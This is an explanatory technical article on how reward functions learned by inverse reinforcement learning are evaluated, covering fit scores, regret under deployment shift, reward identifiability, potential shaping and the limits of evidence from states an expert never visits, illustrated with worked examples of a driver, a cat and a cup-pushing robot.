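# Evaluating reward functions learned by inverse reinforcement learning: on the demonstration distribution and under deployment shift

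## What are the two ways of judging a learned reward?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function, a numerical account of what an agent is trying to achieve, from a record of the agent's behaviour. The observed agent is called the expert, and it can be a taxi driver, a helicopter pilot, an animal or a computer program. Stuart Russell proposed the problem in 1998, and *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave it its first formal treatment.

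The methods appeal to engineers because good reward functions are hard to write by hand. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car merging onto a busy motorway. A designer can award a point for every action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the traffic alongside, and deduct a point for every action that moves it further away. That rule ignores the gap to the cars in front and behind, so the designer must add more rules and balance them against each other. An IRL method instead starts with recordings of people merging and infers a reward that would explain their behaviour.

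A reward learned by inverse reinforcement learning can be evaluated in-distribution or under deployment shift. In-distribution evaluation uses the conditions under which the expert was recorded, and measures either how well the learned reward fits the demonstrations or what behaviour it produces in that same environment. Deployment-shift evaluation changes the starting point, the environment, the discounting or the machine, and measures the behaviour that the learned reward produces under the new conditions. A learned reward can pass the first kind of test perfectly and still fail the second badly.

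### The formal setting

Most work on IRL models the expert's situation as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics $P(s' \mid s,a)$ (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a distribution $\nu$ over start states, a reward function $R(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The discount factor sets how much the future counts: at $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away is worth about 35 per cent of the same reward now. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. If $M$ stands for everything in the environment except the reward, the value of a policy is the discounted reward that it collects on average:

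$$J_M(\pi; R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

A second way of writing this value matters for everything that follows. The occupancy measure $\mu_M^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times that a policy visits state $s$ and takes action $a$ there. Multiplying each entry by the reward for that state and action, and adding up, gives the value again:

$$J_M(\pi; R) = \sum_{s,a} \mu_M^{\pi}(s,a)\, R(s,a).$$

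Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a policy's value can be computed in two steps. The policy and the environment determine the occupancy measure, independently of the reward. The value is then the sum of the rewards weighted by that measure, so it is linear in the reward. Reward in a state that a policy never reaches therefore adds nothing to that policy's value. The expert's occupancy measure in the training environment is, up to scale, the demonstration distribution, so it shows where the data are dense, sparse or absent.

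Arora and Doshi define the IRL problem as finding the reward that best explains an expert's trajectories (sequences of states and actions), given a Markov decision process without its reward. To determine which reward explains them best, a method must assume something about how reward leads to behaviour. Ng and Russell assumed that the expert acts optimally. Since people make mistakes, many later methods assume an entropy-regularised expert, who trades reward against randomness and so takes every action with positive probability. Such an expert chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$, where $Q$ is the long-run value of the action, including a bonus for future randomness, and $\alpha$ sets the size of that bonus. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes this as the most popular formulation of the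 problem. Skalse and Abate defend it as a rough model of human limits, using the example of a traveller who prefers a direct train to a slightly faster route on which missing one connection would lose more time than the route saves.

### Three scores

Here, $R$ is the true reward, $\hat R$ the learned reward, $\pi_E$ the expert's policy, and $\pi_M(R)$ the optimal policy for $R$ in environment $M$.

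**Fit to the demonstrations.** An evaluator can withhold some of the expert's trajectories and compute the probability that the learned reward, together with the assumed model of the expert, gives to the actions in them. This is held-out likelihood. The alternative is to ask how suboptimal the expert looks under the learned reward:

$$\mathrm{Gap}_M(\hat R) = \max_{\pi} J_M(\pi; \hat R) - J_M(\pi_E; \hat R).$$

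A gap of zero means that the expert's behaviour is optimal for $\hat R$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) argue in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, with finitely many demonstrations, the most one can ask of an IRL algorithm is that this gap be small with high probability. If the expert is simply optimal, this can be easy to achieve, because a reward that is constant everywhere makes every policy optimal and so has a gap of zero. Held-out likelihood under an entropy-regularised model rules out the constant reward, because that reward then predicts that the expert acts at random.

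**Regret in the training environment.** Regret is the true reward lost by following the policy that is optimal for the learned reward:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_M(\hat R) = J_M(\pi_M(R); R) - J_M(\pi_M(\hat R); R).$$

The gap measures how well the expert does under the learned reward $\hat R$, whereas regret measures how well a policy optimised for $\hat R$ does under the true reward. If several policies are optimal for $\hat R$, a cautious evaluator uses the one that does worst under the true reward. Entropy regularisation removes such ties by making the optimal policy unique.

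**Regret after a shift.** The formula is the same, but a new environment $M'$ replaces $M$, so both policies come from planning again in $M'$. A learned reward will seldom be used in just one new environment, so Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour define transfer over a set of dynamics. A reward is $\varepsilon$-transferable to the set if its regret is at most $\varepsilon$ under every member. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) aim to minimise the largest regret over the set. Transferability therefore depends on which dynamics the set includes. For example, a reward that transfers to every dry road in a set may still fail on ice.

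An invented example shows how the scores can disagree. A delivery driver must choose between a bridge and a tunnel. Both lead to the customer, and the driver has no further choices after taking one. The true reward is 10 for the delivery minus 1 for each minute of driving. The bridge takes three minutes and the tunnel five, so without discounting the bridge is worth 7 and the tunnel 5. Suppose an IRL method instead returns a reward of 2 for entering the bridge and 0 for everything else. An optimal driver takes the bridge under either reward, so the gap and the training regret are both zero. Held-out likelihood is also the same for both rewards, because the bridge is worth 2 points more than the tunnel under each, and an entropy-regularised driver with $\alpha = 1$ therefore takes it about 88 per cent of the time.

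Then roadworks lengthen the bridge crossing to nine minutes. Under the true reward, the bridge is now worth 1 and the tunnel is still worth 5. A driver following the learned reward still takes the bridge, so the regret is 4. This happens because the two rewards were equivalent only under the training dynamics. Missing data did not cause it, since the demonstrations cover the fork, which is the only place with a choice.

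### Which scores need the true reward

Only the fit score can be computed from recordings alone. Both regrets contain $R$, the reward that IRL is meant to recover, so researchers compute them in benchmarks, where they write down a true reward, derive the expert's behaviour from it and hide the reward from the learner. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built their experiments on synthetic environments for this reason and list validation on real behavioural data as an open problem.

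An evaluator who can run the policy in the training environment can bound its training regret without knowing the full true reward function, by comparing the policy's behaviour with the expert's. Value is linear in the occupancy measure, so a policy that visits states and actions exactly as often as an optimal expert has no regret, whatever the true reward is. If the frequencies match only roughly, the regret is at most the total mismatch times the largest absolute reward. After a shift, the evaluator has no expert behaviour to compare with unless the expert demonstrates the task again under the new conditions, which is expensive.

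Many experimenters use a task measure in place of the true reward. For example, *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) reports the success rate on a maze task and the number of subtasks completed in a simulated kitchen. For two higher-dimensional tasks, it reports whether the learned reward distinguishes good trajectories from poor ones. These results measure regret after a shift only if the experimenter also changes the conditions between learning and testing.

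Arora and Doshi give two reasons not to measure the distance between $\hat R$ and $R$ directly. Doubling a reward, or adding a constant to it, moves it far from the original without changing the optimal policy, while two rewards that agree nearly everywhere can produce very different behaviour because of the few entries on which they differ. Counting the states in which two policies disagree is also unreliable, because a single wrong action may ruin the task. They settle on inverse learning error, the difference between the value functions of the expert's policy and the learned one, both computed with the true reward. This is similar to training regret, but it covers every state, including those from which the expert never started. It therefore gives some warning of problems from new start states, but none of problems under new dynamics.

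Distances between rewards remain a useful diagnostic once a convention selects one reward from each set of equivalent rewards. Tran and colleagues fix the average reward in each state, then report the correlation between learned and true rewards separately for states where they had observed the expert in question and for states observed only from other experts.

### What can change after training

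Changing the start state does not change the dynamics. For example, a robot arm might find the object on the left of the table instead of the right. The learned reward may then be wrong because the demonstrations contain little or no data on the states the arm now visits.

New dynamics also introduce the other danger, shown in the bridge example. Villin and colleagues mention the mass and friction of the objects a robot handles, and road conditions in a driving simulator. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a reward learned from drivers recorded on a closed test track that must then work on city streets. Tran and colleagues imagine a planner who closes a train line and wants to know how commuters with different tastes will re-route. A change of dynamics may also push the agent into unfamiliar states, which combines the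 two causes of failure, but it doesn't have to. In two of their three test domains, Tran and colleagues found that ordinary trajectories already exposed the features relevant to reward, and that plausible changes to the dynamics produced no clear shift into unfamiliar states.

Hao and colleagues also allow the discount factor and the strength of the entropy term to differ between the two environments. An impatient expert's choices depend little on rewards many steps ahead, so they are weak evidence about those rewards, which a more patient learner will plan around.

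The agent may also change. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour ask whether a reward learned from one car in one city could train a different car in a different city. If the new agent has the same actions, the change is formally a change of dynamics, since the same action now leads to different next states. If it has new actions, a reward defined on states and actions does not cover them. Arora and Doshi describe a similar case, where the learner's environment contains additional states and someone must extend the reward to them.

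The form of the reward also matters. A reward may depend on the outcome, $R(s,a,s')$, or only on the state and action, $R(s,a)$, and researchers often convert the first into the second by averaging over next states. Skalse and Abate stress that the two are equivalent only for one set of dynamics. Suppose a robot earns a point whenever a cup it pushes stays upright, which happens nine times in ten on the training table. The averaged reward for pushing is then 0.9. On a slippery table where half the cups fall, the averaged reward is still 0.9, although the robot now earns only 0.5 points per push on average under the original reward.

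A shift can also occur without any change in the environment. A learner that optimises the learned reward goes wherever that reward is high, which may be somewhere the expert never went. In principle, the fit score catches the worst cases, because the expert would look suboptimal if a policy could easily reach a state with a wrongly high reward. But this depends on how well the evaluator maximises the learned reward when computing the gap. An evaluator who searches only among policies close to the expert's will miss such a state, and a stronger optimiser may find it later. Training regret detects this failure only if someone runs the optimised policy and scores it with the true reward.

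A related weakness of policies copied directly from demonstrations is that small errors carry them into states the data do not contain. One remedy, described in Stanford's *cs237b lecture 12*, is to run the current policy, ask the expert what they would have done at each step, add the answers to the data and retrain.

### Why the distinction matters more for rewards than for copied policies

Behaviour cloning fits a policy directly to the expert's recorded states and actions, without learning a reward. It isn't meant to guarantee performance in other environments, so in-distribution evaluation is a fair test of it. IRL learns a reward first, then needs planning or reinforcement learning to turn that reward into a policy. Hao and colleagues say that imitation can be enough to perform well in the environment that supplied the demonstrations, but that IRL becomes crucial when the target environment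 differs.

The argument for learning a reward rather than learning a policy directly is as old as the field. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) quotes Ng and Russell, who called the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Arora and Doshi, who credit the point to Russell, explain that even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the dynamics, is likely to make a learned policy unusable because it is hard to revise. The reward still applies after the change, so the learner can use it to plan again. Tran and colleagues borrow terms from economics to describe rewards as part of the agent's motives, and a policy as the result of pursuing those motives in a particular environment.

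In-distribution evaluation cannot test this claim, which is about what happens outside the training conditions. Under the training conditions, a good clone and a good learned reward produce much the same behaviour. Tran and colleagues found that behaviour cloning was competitive in a simulated recommender system when nothing had shifted.

The argument that rewards transfer better than policies is persuasive for the expert's true reward, but it may not hold for a learned one. An IRL method returns some reward that explains the behaviour, and the bridge example shows that this reward can differ from the true one. Skalse and Abate prove that, under the standard models of the expert, this ambiguity is harmless when the learned reward is used in the environment where it was learned, but that this guarantee does not extend to new environments.

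### Reproducing behaviour and learning what the expert wants

In their abstract, Ng and Russell said IRL could be used to acquire skilled behaviour from an expert (apprenticeship) or to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) treated these as separate tasks with separate solutions. They observed that in some applications, such as eliciting a person's preferences, knowing the reward is a goal in itself.

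For apprenticeship in a fixed environment, the learned reward is only a means to a good policy. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm for experts whose reward is a weighted sum of known features. They showed that the algorithm's policy performs nearly as well as the expert's under the expert's unknown reward, though the algorithm may never recover that reward. Training regret is therefore the right score here. Where the true reward is unavailable, fit to the demonstrations is a reasonable substitute, subject to the caution above about constant rewards and weak optimisers.

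Learning what the expert wants is more demanding. Skalse and Abate write that whether the inferred preferences match the demonstrator's real intentions is not fundamentally important for imitation, but is crucial for understanding an agent's motives. What someone wants includes what they would do in other circumstances, so the reward should be judged by regret after a shift, across all the environments the conclusion is meant to cover. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar distinction using different measures. It measures imitation by the divergence between the expert's and learner's trajectories, and treats error in the reward's parameters as an additional question.

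The two purposes are easy to confuse because a project can move from one to the other without changing its method. A team that trains a driving policy on a test track needs only apprenticeship. If it then reuses the learned reward on city streets, it is relying on a claim about what the drivers wanted, and low training regret on the track is no evidence for that claim.

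## Why can many reward functions pass the same test on the demonstrations?

In-distribution tests evaluate a reward by the behaviour it produces, so if two rewards produce the same behaviour in the training environment, more demonstrations will not help tell them apart.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) turns this observation into a general method. It treats a data source as a function from the true reward to data, such as the expert's policy, and groups together all the rewards that produce the same data. With unlimited data, a learner can identify the group containing the true reward, but it has no grounds for preferring one member of the group to another. Knowing the group is enough for some uses, such as finding an optimal policy for the training environment when every reward in the group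 has the same optimal policies there.

To describe a group, one can start from any reward in it and list the changes that keep the behaviour the same.

### Changes that leave the expert's behaviour alone

The simplest change adds the same number $c$ to every reward. If the task never ends, every policy gains $c/(1-\gamma)$ in value, and the ranking of policies stays the same. According to *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), observers cannot determine $c$ by watching experts, even if two experts pursue the same reward in different environments. If the task ends, the constant can change the ranking unless every policy collects it for the same number of steps. In the bridge example, adding 2 points for every minute on the road makes the three-minute bridge worth 13 and the five-minute tunnel worth 15, so the driver would now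 choose the slower route.

Multiplying every reward by a positive number also preserves the ranking, since it multiplies every policy's value by that number. But it changes the behaviour of an entropy-regularised expert. With $\alpha = 1$, doubling the rewards in the bridge example raises the driver's chance of taking the bridge from 88 to 98 per cent. An observer can therefore recover the scale of the reward if they know $\alpha$, but not otherwise, because doubling both the reward and $\alpha$ leaves the behaviour unchanged.

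Potential shaping can alter a reward beyond recognition. It starts from a potential $\Phi$, an arbitrary function that assigns a number to each state, and adds the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current one:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Adding up the extra terms along any trajectory $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ gives

$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

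The sum is so simple because each step adds $\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})$ and the next step subtracts it again. Only the first potential has nothing to cancel it, and the leftover at the far end shrinks to zero. Averaging over trajectories gives

$$J_M(\pi; R') = J_M(\pi; R) - \mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim \nu}\left[\Phi(s_0)\right].$$

The last term is the same for every policy, because a policy doesn't affect where it starts. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's value by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves optimal policies under any dynamics. This holds because the dynamics affect which trajectories occur, but the cancellation happens along every trajectory.

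For example, suppose a cat moves between a hall and a sunny kitchen. It starts in the hall, and at each step it can rest where it is or walk to the other room. The discount factor is 0.9, the hall has potential 5, and the kitchen has potential 20. Walking from the hall to the kitchen earns nothing under the true reward, but with these potentials it earns $0 + 0.9 \times 20 - 5 = 13$. The other entries follow in the same way.

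| The cat's step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rest in the hall | 1 | 0.5 |
| Walk from hall to kitchen | 0 | 13 |
| Rest in the kitchen | 2 | 0 |
| Walk from kitchen to hall | 0 | −15.5 |

Under the true reward, walking to the kitchen and staying there is worth 18, resting in the hall forever is worth 10, and pacing back and forth is worth 0. Under the shaped reward, the same three policies are worth 13, 5 and −5. Shaping lowers every value by 5, the potential of the hall, so the order stays the same. Yet someone who read the shaped reward as a description of the cat's preferences would conclude that it greatly enjoys arriving in the kitchen but is indifferent to being there.

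The two rewards in the bridge example are related in the same way. If each route counts as a single step, the true reward is 7 for the bridge and 5 for the tunnel, and a potential of 5 at the fork turns these into the learned reward's 2 and 0. Adding a constant $c$ in an endless task is also shaping, with a potential of $-c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state. For tasks that end, Skalse and colleagues require the potential to be zero in the final state. Otherwise, a term that depends on when the trajectory finished remains after the cancellation. This caused the problem when the driver earned 2 extra points per minute.

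Shaping a zero reward produces a table of numbers that looks informative but gives every policy the same value. Skalse and Abate call every reward with this property trivial. Constant rewards, which pass the gap test without explaining anything, are the easiest trivial rewards to recognise.

Another change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. Skalse and Abate call it $S'$-redistribution, where $S'$ stands for the next state. The robot in the earlier example gets 1 point whenever the cup it pushes stays upright, which happens nine times in ten, so its average reward is 0.9. Giving 0 points for an upright cup and 9 for a fallen one produces the same average. The two reward functions therefore give every policy the same value in the training environment, even though the second rewards only fallen cups.

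If the robot has a second action, its choice between the two can sometimes distinguish the original version from the reversed one. Suppose it also has a rougher push that topples half the cups. If reward depends only on what happens to the cup, this push is worth 0.5 under the original version and 4.5 under the reversed one. But if reward may also depend on the action, someone can redistribute it separately for each push, and the choice no longer distinguishes the versions. $S'$-redistribution can also assign any reward to outcomes that never occur, because they don't affect the average.

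The last change is to the reward in states that no policy can reach from the permitted start states. This reward can take any value. Skalse and Abate delete such states from the model, which is harmless unless the start states or the dynamics later change.

States that the expert could reach but avoids are different, because avoiding them is evidence about their reward. An optimal expert would have gone there if the reward had been high enough to justify the detour, so the behaviour sets an upper limit on the reward but no lower limit. Similarly, a shopper who never enters a particular shop may find it slightly dull or may dread it. The catalogue therefore includes both causes of failure after a shift. One is missing data, as with unvisited states. The other can remain however thoroughly the expert explores, because $S'$-redistribution can relate two rewards that are equivalent only under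 the training dynamics.

Skalse and Abate prove that, when every state is reachable, two rewards rank all policies identically under given dynamics and a given discount factor if and only if some combination of potential shaping, $S'$-redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other.

### What an observer can infer from each kind of expert

How much of this freedom remains depends on how the expert turns reward into behaviour. Ng and Russell studied an expert who is strictly optimal and whose reward depends only on the state. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of next-state probabilities when the expert chooses the actions, and $P_a$ the matrix when the agent takes action $a$ in every state. The values of the states under the expert's policy satisfy $V = R + \gamma P_\pi V$, so $V = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$. The expert is optimal if switching to another action for one step never leads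 to better states on average, which means that $P_\pi V \ge P_a V$ in every entry. Substituting for $V$ gives Ng and Russell's condition:

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

These inequalities are linear in $R$, and a reward of zero always satisfies them. If two rewards satisfy them, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either. The set of solutions is usually very large. Suppose the cat's reward depended only on which room it was in, and an observer saw it walk to the kitchen and stay. The inequalities then require only that the kitchen's reward be at least as high as the hall's. Rewards of 1 for the hall and 2 for the kitchen pass, as do −100 and 3, or 0 and 0.

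Skalse and Abate give the general version, for rewards that may depend on the state, the action and the outcome. A reward $\hat R$ has the same optimal policies as the true reward exactly when there is some function $\psi$ of the state for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[\hat R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\psi(s')\right] \le \psi(s),$$

with equality for the actions that are optimal under the true reward and for no others. One can therefore invent any value $\psi(s)$ for each state. The optimal actions must deliver exactly that value, and every other action must fall short of it, by as little or as much as one likes. In the cat's case there are two invented values and two shortfalls, which makes four free numbers for a table with four entries. Watching an optimal cat can rule out whole regions of reward tables, but it never establishes an exact relation between the entries.

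Even this result assumes that the expert takes every optimal action at least sometimes. If an expert has two equally good routes and always drives the left-hand one, an observer cannot tell whether the right-hand one is just as good or worse. Skalse and Abate show that demonstrations from such an expert may not even determine the set of optimal policies.

An observer can learn more from a noisy expert, because the frequency of each mistake is evidence of how costly it is. Two models of noise are common. A Boltzmann-rational expert works out the optimal long-run value of each action correctly, then chooses with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q^\star(s,a))$, where $\beta$ sets how reliably it picks the best. The entropy-regularised expert of the previous section, also known as the maximum-causal-entropy expert, differs in that its values already allow for its own future randomness.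 In both cases the ratio of two action probabilities gives the difference between their values. For the entropy-regularised expert,

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) = \alpha \log \frac{\pi_E(a \mid s)}{\pi_E(b \mid s)}.$$

The driver who takes the bridge 88 per cent of the time must value it about 2 points above the tunnel. But adding the same number to both values leaves the predicted choice probabilities unchanged, so values of 7 and 5 fit the data as well as 2 and 0.

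Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, characterise every reward that fits an entropy-regularised expert. For such an expert, $\alpha \log \pi_E(a \mid s)$ equals $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $V$ is the value of the state including the entropy bonus. The action's value $Q(s,a)$ is in turn the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. Combining the two and rearranging gives

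$$R_v(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi_E(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[v(s')\right].$$

The notation changes from $V$ to $v$ because $v$ can be any function of the state. For any $v$, the expert's policy is optimal for $R_v$ in the entropy-regularised sense, and $v$ is its value function. Counting unknowns gives the same result. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the reward has $|S| \times |A|$ entries, but the policy has only $|S| \times (|A| - 1)$ independent entries because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. This leaves one unknown per state, which the choice of $v$ determines.

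Skalse and Abate prove the corresponding result for rewards that may also depend on the outcome. Under both noisy models, the expert's policy determines the reward only up to potential shaping and $S'$-redistribution. Cao and colleagues' formula does not include $S'$-redistribution because their rewards depend only on state and action, which leaves nothing to move between outcomes. Neither result includes scaling because both hold for a known noise level.

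Economists had reached the same limit earlier with dynamic discrete choice models, which explain sequences of decisions by an unobserved payoff plus noise. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar with the central result in 2002. It concludes that narrowing down the reward further requires either restricting its form or adopting a convention that fixes the potential.

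The result depends on the kind of noise. In an earlier paper, *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour studied a wider family of penalties that make an expert's behaviour less extreme, and found that identifying the reward up to potential shaping requires using entropy. An observer who picks the entropy model for convenience is therefore also assuming much of what makes the reward identifiable.

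The theorems of Cao and colleagues and of Skalse and Abate cover finite sets of states and actions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends the identifiability result to continuous states and actions, for tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. It shows that two rewards give an entropy-regularised expert the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ by a shaping term plus changes on a set of states and actions that the expert visits with probability zero. These changes are allowed because an expert in a continuous space has probability zero of passing through any particular point, so its behaviour cannot constrain the reward at single points.

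The proof uses the advantage of an action, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average choice in the same state. A reward function is a shaping term exactly when every action has zero advantage under every policy. If the reward also includes changes on a null set, advantages are still zero wherever the policy visits, but not necessarily elsewhere.

All entropy-regularised experts in the same environment have the same null sets, because each takes every action with positive probability. The start states and the dynamics alone therefore determine where the demonstrations reveal nothing about the reward. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the combinations of weights that behaviour cannot identify are also the same whatever the true weights are. An evaluator with a model of the environment could work out these combinations before recording any demonstrations.

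### Why the in-distribution scores come out equal

Held-out likelihood depends on the learned reward only through the policy it implies. If two rewards imply the same policy, they give the same probability to every action in every trajectory, so a larger test set does not help distinguish them.

The gap between the best achievable value and the expert's value is no more sensitive to these transformations. Shaping lowers both values by the same amount, which leaves the gap unchanged, and $S'$-redistribution changes neither value. Scaling multiplies the gap, but a gap of zero stays zero. Training regret is also zero for any reward that ranks policies in the same order as the true reward, because both rewards have the same best policies.

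Using both fit scores adds little, because a good result on one does not independently confirm the other. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that, for an entropy-regularised expert, the gap computed with the entropy bonus equals $\alpha$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's trajectory distribution and the one the learned reward implies. This divergence measures how much probability the second distribution fails to give to what the expert does. Held-out likelihood measures the same thing up to a constant. The two scores agree with unlimited data, but in a finite sample they can differ if the environment is random, because lucky and unlucky transitions affect them differently.

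Setting $v = 0$ in the formula of Cao and colleagues gives a reward that scores perfectly but is just $\alpha \log \pi_E(a \mid s)$, the logarithm of the expert's own action probabilities scaled by $\alpha$. For the driver, it is about −0.13 for the bridge and −2.13 for the tunnel. *Fast Rates* describes such rewards as myopic because every state has a value of zero, so an agent can behave optimally by looking only at the next reward. Anyone who has trained a behaviour clone can produce such a reward by taking the logarithm of the clone's probabilities. This reward will score exactly as well on held-out demonstrations as the clone does, but it contains no information about the expert's aims that the clone lacked.

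The true reward also scores perfectly, and as a function of state and action it equals this myopic reward plus a shaping term. So only the shaping term makes the true reward more useful than a relabelled clone, and the demonstrations do not determine that term.

### When the ambiguity does no harm

This ambiguity matters less when the learned reward is used only in the training environment. Skalse and Abate show that if a learner fits a Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised expert with the correct model and unlimited data, the learned reward ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does under the training dynamics and discount factor. The two rewards therefore have the same optimal policies, so a planner loses nothing by using the learned reward there, even if that reward looks as strange as the cat's shaped one.

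Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, which came two decades earlier, doesn't require the learner to identify the reward even up to shaping. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$. In driving, the features might record speed, lane position and collisions. Let $\bar\phi(\pi)$ be the discounted total of each feature that a policy collects on average. Since value is linear in the reward, $J_M(\pi; R) = w \cdot \bar\phi(\pi)$, and the difference between the learner's value and the expert's obeys

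$$\left|J_M(\pi; R) - J_M(\pi_E; R)\right| = \left|w \cdot \left(\bar\phi(\pi) - \bar\phi(\pi_E)\right)\right| \le \|w\| \, \left\|\bar\phi(\pi) - \bar\phi(\pi_E)\right\|.$$

This bound depends on the true weights only through their overall size. If the learner's feature totals are close to the expert's, its value is also close to the expert's under every reward of that size that is linear in the features. The true reward is one of these, so the learner does not have to identify it.

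The cat's true reward fits this form, with a feature for rest in the hall weighted 1 and a feature for rest in the kitchen weighted 2. A cat that goes straight to the kitchen collects 0 discounted steps of rest in the hall and 9 in the kitchen. Suppose a learner collects 0.1 and 8.8 instead. The vectors of feature totals are about 0.22 apart and the weight vector has length about 2.24, so the learner can lose at most their product, 0.5, and it actually loses 0.3.

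Abbeel and Ng's algorithm uses rewards only as a means of matching the expert's features. In each round, it finds the reward weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, then computes an optimal policy for those weights and adds it to the list of policies. The algorithm stops when no weights give the expert more than a small margin, which means that some mixture of the listed policies nearly matches the expert's features.

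The guarantee covers only what the features record. If the cat also minds a draught by the kitchen door and no feature records it, a learner could match the expert's totals for rest and still spend far more time in the draught than the expert does. Matching the full occupancy measure, as described in the previous section, avoids this risk but requires the learner to reproduce how often the expert takes every action in every state. The guarantee also compares the learner with the expert rather than with the best possible policy, so a learner that matches a mediocre expert will also be mediocre.

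The result on policy rankings depends on two conditions. The expert must behave as the model assumes, which Skalse and Abate themselves call unrealistic, and the learned reward must be used in the environment where it was learned. The second condition matters because the potentials cancel only if the planner uses the same discount rate, and $S'$-redistribution preserves an action's average reward only under the transition probabilities used to compute that average.

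The result is weaker when the expert is strictly optimal, even if both conditions hold. Demonstrations that include every optimal action determine which policies are optimal, but Skalse and Abate prove that they generally do not determine how the remaining policies rank. Only environments with a single state and two actions are exempt. In larger environments, the demonstrations determine the ranking only in special cases, such as when the expert's behaviour shows that every action is optimal in every state.

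Suppose the reward learned from the cat is 2 for resting in the kitchen, 1 for walking in either direction and 0 for resting in the hall. Going to the kitchen and staying there is still the only optimal policy, so the reward fits an optimal cat's demonstrations perfectly. But pacing is now worth 10 and resting in the hall is worth 0, the reverse of their values under the true reward.

This can matter without any shift, because reinforcement learning often doesn't reach the optimum. If training produces one policy that paces and another that rests in the hall, the pacing policy scores higher under the learned reward but is worthless under the true reward. An optimal expert's demonstrations guarantee zero training regret only if the learner fully optimises the learned reward.

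## What goes wrong in states the expert never visited?

Suppose the agent meets different states after training, but the environment is otherwise unchanged. Every action still leads where it did before, so potential shaping and $S'$-redistribution do no harm. A learned reward can still fail because demonstrations contain little or no evidence about states the expert never visited. The amount of evidence depends on whether the expert could have entered those states.

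### What avoiding a state reveals

In an invented environment with a discount factor of 0.9, the expert starts in state S, which gives no reward, and can go to G or X. G gives a reward of 1 per step and is absorbing, meaning that an agent never leaves it. From X, the expert could stay there or move to G. The expert always goes straight from S to G.

Being in G is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, so going there from S is worth 9. Let $x$ be the reward per step in X. Going to X and staying would be worth $0.9 \times 10x = 9x$, and passing through X on the way to G would be worth $0.9(x + 9) = 0.9x + 8.1$. The expert's choice is optimal only if neither value exceeds 9, which in both cases requires $x \le 1$. The demonstrations set no lower limit on $x$, so they are consistent with both a true value of −10 and a learned value of 0.

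The upper limit on $x$ rises with X's distance from S. If X were $k$ steps from S, with no reward along the way, going there and staying would be worth $0.9^k \times 10x$, and the limit would be $0.9^{1-k}$, or about 2.6 at ten steps and 175 at fifty. If the expert cannot reach a state, its behaviour sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on that state's reward.

Some situations are missing from the data because they never came up. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *Verification and Learning Using Explanations*, imagine recordings of a driver who always stops for people walking dogs. Dogs on their own are rare, and none appears in the recordings. One reward that fits this data ignores dogs, while others reward stopping for pedestrians with dogs, for pedestrians or dogs, or for any object, including a plastic bag. The driver intends to stop for pedestrians or dogs, but a car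 that has learned to stop for pedestrians with dogs may not stop for a dog alone. The driver never chose to avoid lone dogs, so their absence does not even set an upper limit on the reward in those situations. More data of the same kind may not help. In the paper's experiments, extra demonstrations, or preferences between trajectories, did not guarantee a better reward.

Deriving the limit on X also required knowing that the expert could enter X and what would have happened next. An observer with only the expert's recordings and no model of the environment knows neither. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) work out the consequence for an expert who never randomises. A reward is certain to make this expert optimal only if, in every state the expert visits, no other action earns more immediate reward than the expert's own.

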